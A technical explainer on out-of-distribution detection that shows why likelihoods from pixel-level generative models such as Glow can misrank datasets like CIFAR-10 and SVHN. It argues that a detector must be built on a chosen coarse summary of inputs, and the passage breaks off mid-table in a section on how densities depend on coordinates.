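# Coarse-grained representations for out-of-distribution detection: choosing which attributes a model should capture

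## What out-of-distribution detection asks, and what a summary of an input is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system was built for. In-distribution data come from the distribution that the system learned from, or that its operators intend it to handle. An OOD input comes from some other distribution, called an out-distribution, and is one that the operator wants flagged. A long-standing approach is to fit a probability model to in-distribution data and flag inputs that the model assigns low probability. Whether this works depends heavily on whether the model describes every detail of an input or only a coarse-grained representation (a summary, for short), which keeps some attributes and drops the others.

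Out-of-distribution detection is needed because an ordinary classifier cannot reject an input. It assigns every input a label from a fixed list, often with high confidence even when the label is wrong. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a user uploading a selfie to a food classifier. The classifier should reject the picture, but without a detector it will label it as a food. Similarly, a self-driving system should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters a scene unlike anything in its training.

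Safety engineers formalize the problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. Their safety argument holds only within that domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a traffic-sign detector developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign. The car has left its domain, but nothing on board detects this unless someone has built a monitor for it. The same concern arises in aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies software that finds the runway in camera images during landing, and notes that the European aviation safety agency is among the authorities calling for OOD monitoring.

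### Flagging the improbable

Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) described the basic idea, which is to measure how novel each input is. Industrial users were wary of neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error. He tested the method on the monitoring of oil pipelines. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) describes the modern form, in which a model is fitted to the probability distribution of the training inputs. If the model fits well, it should assign OOD inputs low probability. The paper adds that researchers long thought this approach hopeless for images and sound because nobody could fit a good enough model.

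Deep learning supplied such models. A generative model describes the probability of inputs themselves, whereas a classifier only describes the probability of labels once the input is given. The probability or density that a generative model assigns to an input is the input's likelihood. Four kinds of model matter here:

- An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN++ for images, predicts each part of an input from the parts before it, and the product of these predictions is the likelihood of the whole.
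- A normalizing flow, such as Glow, is an invertible network that turns inputs into simple random noise. The likelihood follows from the density of that noise and from how much the network stretches or squeezes space around the input.
- A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a code and rebuilds the input from it, and its training pushes up a lower bound on the likelihood.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted inputs a little at a time, until it can start from pure noise and arrive at a new input. Its training objective also gives a bound on the likelihood.

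### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector gives each input a single score, whatever model it uses. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define a detector by a score S(x) and a threshold λ. The detector flags x as OOD when S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise. Under Bishop's recipe, a natural score is −log₂ p(x), the number of bits needed to encode the input under the model. Less probable inputs get higher scores, so an input of probability 1/2 scores 1 bit and an input of probability 1/1024 scores 10.

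The detector can go wrong by flagging an in-distribution input or by missing an OOD one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged). Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give in-distribution inputs the more suspicious scores. The AUROC depends on the OOD inputs used in the test, so a detector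 may do well on one out-distribution and badly on another.

If the out-distribution were known, the best possible score would be the likelihood ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the input's probability under the out-distribution divided by its probability under the in-distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other score catches more OOD inputs at any given false-alarm rate (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*).

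An operator seldom knows p_ood, and Bishop's recipe avoids needing it by ranking inputs by low p_id alone. This is equivalent to ranking them by the likelihood ratio with p_ood held constant, which assumes that every possible input is equally likely to turn up as an anomaly. That assumption is odd for photographs, because nearly every possible grid of pixels looks like television static. The recipe does work against static, though operators mostly worry about other kinds of anomalies. Serrà and colleagues trained two models on small photographs and measured an AUROC of 1.000 for both when the OOD inputs were random noise.

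### A change in what the input is, or in how it looks

Researchers sort the changes a deployed system meets into two kinds. A semantic shift is a change in what the input is, such as a new class of object or a new topic. A covariate shift is a change in how the input looks or reads while the rule for labelling it correctly stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a classifier for cats and dogs. A fox is a semantic shift, even if it looks like a dog. If the dogs in training sat in front of grass, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, which is also a covariate shift.

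If x is the input and y is its label, covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). Definitions of semantic shift vary more. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in p(y | x), while Yang and colleagues define it as a change in p(y), which also changes p(x). A new class fits either definition reasonably well.

The two kinds also occur together. Fog, for example, affects familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports tests under such shared changes in weather, light or sensor noise. Detectors that rely on statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of around 0.5, which is no better than chance, although they do much better on clean images.

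### Summary and detail

Let s be a function that takes an input x and returns a summary s(x). For a photograph, s(x) might be the kind of object in it, or the kind of object together with the lighting. The detail is everything about x that s(x) leaves out. An attribute is relevant if a change in it should make an input count as OOD, and a nuisance attribute if it should not. Ideally, the summary keeps the relevant attributes and leaves out the nuisance ones.

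The probability of a summary is the total probability of all the inputs that share it. Because x fixes s(x), the probability of x is the probability of its summary times the probability of x among the inputs with that summary. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(x) = log p(s(x)) + log p(x | s(x))

The first term is about the summary and the second is about the detail. For continuous inputs, densities replace probabilities and the split needs coordinates that separate summary from detail, but the two terms mean the same thing. If s(x) = x, the summary keeps everything and the second term is zero. If s(x) is the same for all inputs, the summary takes 0 bits to encode, and a detector that used only the summary could not tell inputs apart.

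A detector that uses the full likelihood adds the two terms, so its score doesn't show which one made an input improbable. For example, suppose a model has learned from photographs of pets, and the summary is the kind of thing in the picture.

| | Probability of the summary | Number of equally likely details | Bits for the summary | Bits for the detail | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo (in-distribution) | 1/2 | 2²⁰ | 1 | 20 | 21 |
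| Truck photo (OOD) | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁵ | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Suppose a model assigns half its probability to dog photos and about a thousandth to truck photos. The dog photos can vary in a million ways, through coat, pose, grass and shadows, while the truck photos have only 32 variants, all showing a flat grey side against a flat sky. A dog photo then has a negative log-likelihood of 21 bits and a truck photo 15, so the full likelihood makes the truck photo 2⁶ = 64 times *more* probable, although its summary, "truck", is 2⁹ = 512 times less probable than "dog". Any threshold low enough to flag the truck also flags the dog. A model of the summary alone assigns 1 bit to the dog and 10 to the truck, so a threshold of 5 bits separates them. Over photos like these, the full model's AUROC is 0 and the summary model's is 1.

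The full model has not necessarily made a mistake about trucks. If we sample pictures from it, dogs will appear 512 times as often as trucks. But the dogs' half of the probability is spread over a million pictures, and the trucks' thousandth over only 32, so each truck picture is more likely than each dog picture. Better training would change neither fact. The problem is that the operator wanted to know how rare this *kind* of picture is, and the likelihood measures how rare this exact picture is.

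The order flips whenever the difference in detail bits (here 15) exceeds the difference in summary bits (here 9). This can easily happen with real images. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes about 3.3 bits. A tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and even at one bit each, they would take about a thousand times as many bits as the class. It is therefore unsurprising that models of raw pixels fail in much this way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a similar point about normalizing flows, which it says capture correlations between pixels more than meaning.

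Dropping detail can make a detector miss anomalies that matter to the operator. A detector that uses only the kind of object will score a dog photo taken through a cracked lens at 1 bit, the same as any other dog photo, and accept it. If the operator cares about cracked lenses, this summary is the wrong choice because it omits the condition of the lens.

### One photograph, two operators

Suppose a system receives a photo of a beagle taken at night. One in 8 of its training photos shows a beagle, and one in 4,096 of those beagle photos was taken at night. Two operators use this same training set, and both flag anything above 10 bits.

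The first operator runs an app that tells people the breed of their dog. Lighting is a nuisance attribute here, so the summary is the breed alone. The beagle takes 3 bits to encode, and the detector accepts the photograph. The second operator uses the classifier in a patrol robot that engineers have validated only in daylight, and wants a warning when the lighting is outside that range. This operator's summary is breed and lighting together, which takes 3 + 12 = 15 bits to encode, so the detector flags the photograph. Both models can be perfectly accurate about the training set. The operators disagree about which changes matter, so no further measurement of the photograph could show that either is mistaken.

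Both operators' views appear in the research literature. Zhang and colleagues agree with the first, and their benchmark counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because it is still a picture of a dog. But the formal definition in the same paper would often imply the opposite. Under that definition, a distribution is OOD if practically all of its probability falls where the reference distribution has practically none. Night photographs would therefore be OOD relative to a purely daytime reference. Counting them as in-distribution requires choosing a summary of each image, in this case its label, and comparing those summaries instead of the pixels.

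In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) side with the second operator. They work on medical images, where a covariate shift can hide or distort the signs a diagnosis depends on. The classifier may still give the right answer by luck, but they would rather discard that answer. They concede that the line between a change a model should tolerate and one a detector should flag is "not universally defined", so they specify which artefacts count as OOD in each experiment, which seems like good practice.

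*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes three conventions for covariate-shifted images. Some work treats them all as OOD, and some treats them all as in-distribution. Research on failure detection counts an image as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly, so retraining the classifier could change the same image of the beagle at night from OOD to in-distribution.

Yang and colleagues advise that the notion of "normal" should be clear and reflect the real task. For example, a detector for things that are not hot dogs should treat French and American hot dogs as the same. A person can state that summary explicitly, but often no one does. Many detectors work on features, the entries of the vector that an encoder (a trained network) produces from an input. The encoder's training then determines which attributes the features capture and how strongly. Anthony and colleagues studied a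 classifier of skin lesions using a common score that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink marks on the skin than for black ones, even though black ink differs more from the reddish lesions. They support the explanation that colour changes fall largely along directions in which the features of ordinary images already vary a lot, and that the score discounts those directions. No one had decided that black ink should matter less than red. Who or what chose the detector's summary is different in each of the nine cases below.

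## Photographs and house numbers: a model of every pixel

The simplest choice is to model the whole image, with every colour value counting towards the likelihood. By 2018 such models could generate convincing small pictures, and many researchers expected them to detect OOD images as well.

### The 2018 experiment

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found the opposite. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes, including dogs, horses and trucks. They then computed likelihoods for unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and for SVHN, which contains images of house numbers from Google Street View. Every image in both datasets has 3,072 colour values.

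Such results are usually given in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of colour values, so lower means more probable. The photographs that Glow was trained on averaged 3.386, the unseen CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, and the house numbers 2.389. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was higher, so a few odd images did not cause the difference. Serrà and colleagues later repeated the comparison and measured an AUROC of 0.083, so a detector that flagged *high* likelihoods would have done quite well.

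The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) needed 2.958 bits per dimension for unseen clothing and only 1.833 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. After training on the celebrity faces of CelebA, Glow again gave house numbers the higher likelihood. After training on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, it gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried the autoregressive model PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder on two pairs, and both failed in the same way. But the problem is not symmetric, because a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers.

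The obvious fixes did not help. Averaging five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have worked either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the part of a flow's likelihood that measures how much the network stretches space around an input, since this term favoured SVHN. They built a version of Glow in which the term is the same for every image, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

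### Three thousand bits against three

The gap is 3.464 − 2.389 = 1.075 bits per colour value, which adds up to 1.075 × 3,072 ≈ 3,302 bits per image. Naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits, about a thousand times less.

"House number" is not one of the ten classes, so a sensible model of the summary would assign it more than 3.3 bits, but only about 16. With 50,000 training photographs and no house number among them, a reasonable estimate of the frequency is around one in 50,000, which corresponds to 16 bits. To bring the average SVHN image level with the average CIFAR-10 photograph, the model would have to lower the probability of house numbers by a further factor of 2³³⁰², or about 10⁹⁹⁴, and no training set could provide enough evidence for that.

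An identity from information theory shows where the bits go. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a version that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let P be the in-distribution, Q the out-distribution and M the model. The average number of bits that M needs for images from Q is H(Q) + D(Q‖M). Here H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the fewest bits that any model could need on average, and D(Q‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits that M wastes because it differs from Q. Subtracting the same expression for P gives

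average bits for Q − average bits for P = [H(Q) − H(P)] + [D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M)]

The second bracket measures unfamiliarity, which is what an operator wants to know, while the first only compares how complicated the two kinds of image are. If Q is simple enough, the sum is negative and the detector ranks the two datasets in the wrong order, even when M fits P very well.

The 2018 figures allow a rough split of the 3,302 bits, because Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow on SVHN itself.

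| Images | Glow trained on | Bits per colour value | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 | 6,319 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needs about 7,339 − 6,319 = 1,020 more bits to encode a house number than one trained on house numbers. The likelihood therefore contains a substantial signal of unfamiliarity. But a CIFAR-10 photograph needs about 10,641 − 6,319 = 4,322 more bits than a house number even when each has its own model, and this difference outweighs the signal. The split between these two effects is approximate, since neither model fits its data perfectly.

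### Why plain images get high likelihoods

Encoding a colour value in a photograph takes 3.464 bits on average, the same as picking one of 11 equally likely options. For house numbers the average is 2.389 bits, equivalent to about five options. House numbers tend to have plain backgrounds, so a pixel's neighbours narrow down its colour further than they do in a photograph of a horse. This small difference adds up over the 3,072 colour values in each image.

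Nalisnick and colleagues partly explained this mathematically. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic curve around the average image and assumed that both datasets share that average, which is nearly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For the version of Glow with constant stretching, SVHN's predicted advantage in log-likelihood is then a weighted sum of the differences in pixel variance between the datasets, with no negative weights. SVHN varies less in all three colour channels (it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it), so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network's parameters. It also implies that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood, which they confirmed.

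Serrà and colleagues proposed complexity as a more general explanation. They scored twelve datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters and digits on black backgrounds, and random noise got the lowest. They measured complexity by the size of each image after lossless compression with a format such as PNG. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, so replacing the deep model with a file compressor would give almost the same detector.

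They also ran a controlled test, averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks until the whole image was one colour. The likelihood rose at each step. This test cannot separate the effects of complexity and variance, because averaging noise also pulls every pixel towards grey. The MNIST digits are better evidence for complexity, because the AUROC against them was 0.001 even though they are mostly pure black, far from the average colour of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

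To correct for image complexity, Serrà and colleagues subtracted each image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood, which amounts to a likelihood ratio. With Glow, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of a hundred other classes. The AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, and only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Even the 0.736 probably overstates how well the method detects CIFAR-100 images, because the comparison used the model's own training images as the in-distribution sample. Against those training images, the AUROC for unseen CIFAR-10 photographs was already 0.618, where an ideal detector would score 0.5.

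### What a flow learns about an image

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces how RealNVP, a flow closely related to Glow, can predict the pixels of a handwritten digit after training only on clothing. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to predict the others, then subtracts the prediction and stretches what remains. A better prediction lets the layer stretch the remainder more without pushing the result away from typical noise, and this raises the likelihood.

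RealNVP commonly splits the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Copying their colour predicts it well in nearly any picture, whether it shows a shirt, a face or a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues made copying harder by hiding the top or bottom half of the image instead. The first layer then predicted badly, but the next layers predicted almost perfectly, even for digits. Training on clothing could not have taught the model to predict the top of a 7 from its bottom. The researchers concluded that the first layer had stored information about one half of the image in the other half, where the next layer could recover it, and this works equally well on unfamiliar images.

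Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can tell the datasets apart if it is explicitly trained to give one high likelihood and the other low likelihood. Ordinary training doesn't produce this separation because local colour patterns add much more to the likelihood than content does. Detection improved when they added a narrow layer to the prediction networks, and when they fitted flows to a trained encoder's features instead of pixels. Other researchers attribute the failure more to errors in the fitted model, or to the fact that in high dimensions most samples lie away from the point of highest density.

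### A linear test that separates the datasets

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, examined how much of this failure is due to deep learning. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels, a model that captures only the average image and the linear correlations between colour values. Its likelihood failed just as badly at detecting SVHN images, with an AUROC of 0.02.

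They then used the same Gaussian to compute the best linear prediction of each colour value in a new image from the values before it, and subtracted that prediction from the actual value. If the image has the same linear correlations as CIFAR-10, these residuals should be uncorrelated. The score is the sum of the squared correlations between residuals at fixed vertical distances. This test reached an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.99 on CelebA against SVHN, using no information about objects. A high AUROC on these popular pairs is therefore weak evidence that a detector captures what is in a picture.

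For a harder test, Wang and colleagues kept CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and took OOD images from CIFAR-100, after removing the classes that overlap. Both datasets come from the same larger collection, so they differ much less in texture and processing. The likelihood of PixelCNN++ scored 0.49 and the linear test 0.60. Running the linear test on the part of each image that a variational autoencoder failed to reproduce raised the score to 0.84, so some information about content can be recovered from a pixel model. However, this method's advantage disappeared on synthetic images with subtler differences, and Wang and colleagues suggested that detectors may have to be designed separately for each problem.

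They also noted that texture sometimes matters. X-rays from different hospitals differ in low-level ways that can cause a diagnostic model to make errors, and a linear test might suit an operator who is worried about this.

### Pixel models in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors mostly keep the pixel model and try to compute a better score from it. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model. It adds noise to an image and measures the model's uncertainty about the clean original. The covariance of the possible originals is proportional to the derivative of the denoiser's output with respect to its input, so it can be estimated by slightly changing the noisy image and measuring how much the output changes. The score sums the largest few eigenvalues of this covariance, which are the variances in the most uncertain directions, over several noise levels.

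EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.869 over twelve pairs of datasets, against 0.817 for the best earlier method tested. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it reached 0.884, while no other method exceeded 0.618. When the roles were swapped, it fell to 0.652. Swapping the roles doesn't change how the datasets differ in content, so EigenScore probably still depends on how hard each dataset is to denoise. Its AUROC also varies with the settings. For CIFAR-100 against CelebA, it was 0.700 in the main results but 0.448 in tests with five fixed noise levels.

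Shoushtari and colleagues argued that a denoiser trained on in-distribution images must make larger errors, on average, on OOD images. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proved that this isn't always true. It writes the difference in average error as the sum of a mismatch term, which is never negative, and a term for how much harder the OOD images are to denoise than the in-distribution ones. If the OOD images are easy enough to denoise, the second term is negative and outweighs the first, so the OOD images get the smaller average error, much as they can get higher likelihoods. The DUO detector combines the denoising error with the sensitivity of the network's intermediate features to small changes in the input. It improved the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest baseline and ran more than 30 times faster than EigenScore.

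DUO still rescores an unchanged pixel model, but it involves a small choice about attributes. It uses features from the layer that best separates ordinary training images from rotated and flipped copies. This favours layers sensitive to orientation and layout, whether or not the operator cares about those attributes.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a continuous normalizing flow, which turns an image into noise through a smooth motion instead of a stack of separate layers. For an in-distribution image, the resulting 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The paper's method, SITN, tests whether the numbers follow that distribution and whether they are free of spatial patterns, then uses the more suspicious result. This is again a new score for the same pixel model. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SITN scored 0.946, compared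 with 0.105 for the flow's likelihood, but against CelebA it scored only 0.671.

On each of the four dataset pairs that both papers use, these AUROCs agree with those of the 2020 linear test to within about 0.01. SITN does detect many kinds of image damage. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 over 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs and was 0.97 for JPEG compression. An operator who regards compression as a nuisance attribute would therefore get many false alarms.

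Kim and Yoon went furthest in changing what the likelihood responds to. Their method, SPEM, compares each image with the training images using the features of an encoder trained on ImageNet. It then adds random noise to the image, adding more if the image is less similar to the training images, and computes the flow's likelihood for the noisy image. Unfamiliar images become noisy, and noise gets a low likelihood. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.026 to 0.992.

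SPEM formally rescores a pixel model, but the pixel model contributes very little to its success, which comes from a summary computed by someone else's encoder. When Kim and Yoon removed the image and gave the flow only the noise, the AUROC was 0.994. The encoder's similarity without the flow scored 0.995, and it matched or beat SPEM on nine of ten dataset pairs. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM surpasses it. To show that the flow can add something, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated the datasets only moderately. SPEM then scored about 0.8, compared with 0.76 for the random numbers alone. However, SVHN was the in-distribution dataset in that test, and the flow's unmodified likelihood had already scored above 0.99 on the same pairs.

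| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear test (Wang and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.60 (overlapping classes removed) |
| EigenScore (Shoushtari and colleagues) | 0.825 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| SITN (Bomatter and colleagues) | 0.946 | 0.671 | not reported |
| SPEM (Kim and Yoon) | 0.992 | 0.983 | not reported |
| Encoder similarity alone (Kim and Yoon) | 0.995 | 0.989 | not reported |

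The CelebA column needs particular caution because the original faces are larger than CIFAR-10 photographs, so one set has to be resized. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged, which blurs them, and 0.502 when the CelebA images were shrunk.

In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closer to scoring fewer attributes. They look for mispronounced sounds in recordings of children reading aloud. Their model, an existing speech synthesiser that is also a continuous flow, describes the whole recording. They score only the stretch that contains one speech sound and treat the rest as context, so the speaker's voice and the room affect the score less. The model is unchanged, and the score still depends on all the acoustic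 detail in that stretch.

Restricting the likelihood in this way gave an AUROC of 0.668, measured relative to a second condition. A score for how straight the sound's path is between data and noise reached 0.738. A speech-recognition system, trained to identify the sounds themselves, reached 0.915.

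## A two-dimensional Gaussian: how the definition of out-of-distribution fixes the summary

Pixel models fail on some out-distributions and succeed on others, and the newer scores built on them mostly changed which out-distributions they fail on. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that every detector fails on some out-distributions, even one built with perfect knowledge of the in-distribution. Its simplest example uses inputs with two numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values.

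### Three distributions with the same likelihoods

Let P, the in-distribution, be a standard Gaussian in the plane. The coordinates x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the density is

p(x) = (1/2π) · exp(−r²/2)

where r is the distance from the origin. Direction does not enter the formula, so the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have density 0.059.

Zhang and colleagues construct two out-distributions from P. To sample from Q, they draw a point from P and flip the sign of x₂ if the coordinates have opposite signs, so all of Q lies in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants. To sample from R, they draw a point from P and move it onto the line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the origin. Neither operation changes r, so log p(x) has the same distribution under P, Q and R. A detector that thresholds log p(x) and wrongly flags 5% of P's points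 will also flag 5% of Q's and R's. The same holds at every other threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

A better density model can't help, because p is already exact. But a plot of a few dozen points would show the difference, and very simple scores can use it. Flagging points whose coordinates have the same sign catches all of Q's points and half of P's, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. No score can do better on Q, because the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is 2 wherever the signs agree and 0 elsewhere. R is easier to detect, because a point from P has probability zero of landing exactly on the line.

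These scores also miss some out-of-distribution points. A third out-distribution, for example, could be a Gaussian with the same centre but twice the standard deviation. Its points tend to lie further out, in no particular direction.

| Score | AUROC on Q | AUROC on R | AUROC on the wider Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the origin (same ranking as −log p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Whether the coordinates have the same sign | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
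| How close the point's direction is to the line x₁ = x₂ | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each score depends on a different summary of the point and performs at chance on at least one out-distribution. The likelihood does as well as possible on the wider Gaussian, where only distance matters.

### Every score misses something

The general result is Proposition 1 of the paper. Take any score, including one computed from the true density p. If different inputs can share a score, then some distribution Q differs from P and yet produces exactly the same distribution of scores. The detector's hit rate on Q equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, so it is guessing. (More exactly, the score must leave some doubt about which input produced it, at least for a set of scores that has positive probability under P.)

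The proof constructs Q one score at a time. Among the inputs with a given score, we choose a subset A that has some but not all of the probability. We multiply the probability of A by a factor λ between 0 and 1, then rescale so that the inputs with this score have the same total probability as before. Repeating this for the other scores changes the distribution of inputs but keeps the distribution of scores the same.

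In the plane, the points with a given likelihood form a circle around the origin. Let A be the arcs where the coordinates have opposite signs, which make up half of each circle. With λ = 1/2, A's share of the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. As λ approaches 0, the construction approaches Zhang and colleagues' Q.

This argument applies however the score is computed, so it covers classifier confidence as well as every detector in the previous section. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and several other repairs all rely on one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. It instead keeps the likelihoods computed at the many internal nodes of its model and compares batches of inputs. Keeping more numbers leaves fewer out-distributions undetectable, but the proof still applies to a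 list of numbers if different inputs can produce the same list.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes or compares detectors should state which out-distributions are relevant. That statement also determines which summary to use.

### From the out-distributions to the summary

Suppose that every out-distribution the operator worries about changes only how common the summaries are. Trucks may become more frequent, for example, but the trucks that appear vary in the same ways as the trucks in P. Then

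q(x) = q(s(x)) · p(x | s(x))

p(x) = p(s(x)) · p(x | s(x))

and dividing one by the other gives

q(x)/p(x) = q(s(x))/p(s(x))

The detail cancels exactly in the likelihood ratio, which is the best possible score by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so the best detector needs only the summary. In the earlier example of pet photographs, the model gave trucks a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰. If half of the out-distribution's pictures are trucks, the ratio is 2⁻¹/2⁻¹⁰ = 512 for each of the 32 variants of truck picture.

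If the out-distribution differs from P only in detail, then q(s) = p(s). Any detector that uses only s then flags OOD inputs exactly as often as in-distribution ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. This is Proposition 1 with the summary in place of the score. This behaviour is right for the dog-breed app on night photographs, provided the mix of breeds is the same as by day, but it would be a serious failure for the patrol robot.

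A summary coarser than s would lose useful evidence. If it merged dogs and trucks into one value, an out-distribution that replaced dogs with trucks would be undetectable. A finer summary, say one that also recorded the lighting, would lose nothing in principle, because the extra factor is the same in q and p and cancels in their ratio. But an operator who doesn't know q can't compute that ratio, and will usually flag improbable summaries instead. Rare lighting would then raise the score even though it is irrelevant. So s is the coarsest summary that keeps all the useful evidence, and the relevant out-distributions determine everything about it except the names of its values. For Q in the plane, s is whether the signs agree, and for the wider Gaussian it is the distance from the origin.

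Real OOD inputs usually differ in both respects. House numbers are a new kind of object and also have plainer backgrounds than CIFAR-10 photographs. The likelihood ratio then has a second factor:

q(x)/p(x) = [q(s(x))/p(s(x))] · [q(x | s(x))/p(x | s(x))]

The second factor is real evidence, and someone who knew it could detect house numbers better by using the whole image. A summary can never improve on the best detector that uses all of x, but it lets us avoid guessing what the detail of unfamiliar inputs looks like. Flagging images with low p(x) amounts to guessing that unfamiliar inputs look like television static.

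### Flagging rare summaries is a further assumption

After choosing s, we still need a way to score its values, because the ratio q(s)/p(s) depends on the unknown q(s). Flagging summaries with low p(s) is optimal when q is uniform over summaries, because the ratio is then a constant divided by p(s). When s is a list of object types, assuming that q is uniform over summaries seems more reasonable than assuming it is uniform over all possible images, but the assumption can still be wrong.

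A detector that flags improbable summaries fails completely for Q in the plane. The right summary is whether the two coordinates have the same sign, and under P both answers have probability 1/2. Each answer takes 1 bit to encode, so the detector can't separate them. The likelihood ratio reaches 0.75, but to use it the operator has to know that Q favours matching signs.

The same thing can happen to the dog app, where one photograph in 8 shows a beagle. If a software fault sent it nothing but beagles, each photograph would take 3 bits to encode and stay under the 10-bit threshold. A beagle is only 8 times as likely with the fault as without it, so a single photograph would be weak evidence of the fault. An operator worried about this kind of fault should monitor how often each breed appears over many photographs.

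### Densities depend on the coordinates

A uniform distribution is also less well defined when the summary is continuous. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) studies how a density changes when the same inputs are encoded differently. If an invertible function f recodes x, the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by the factor by which f stretches space around x. The density falls where f stretches space, because the same probability is spread over a larger region, and rises where f squeezes it.

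For example, suppose the summary is an image's brightness x, as stored in the file on a scale from 0 to 1, and x has density 1.5·√x. Image files store roughly the square root of the physical light intensity, so another engineer might reasonably use z = x² instead.

| | Stored brightness x | Density of x | Light intensity z = x² | Density of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark image | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 1.5 |
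| Bright image | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

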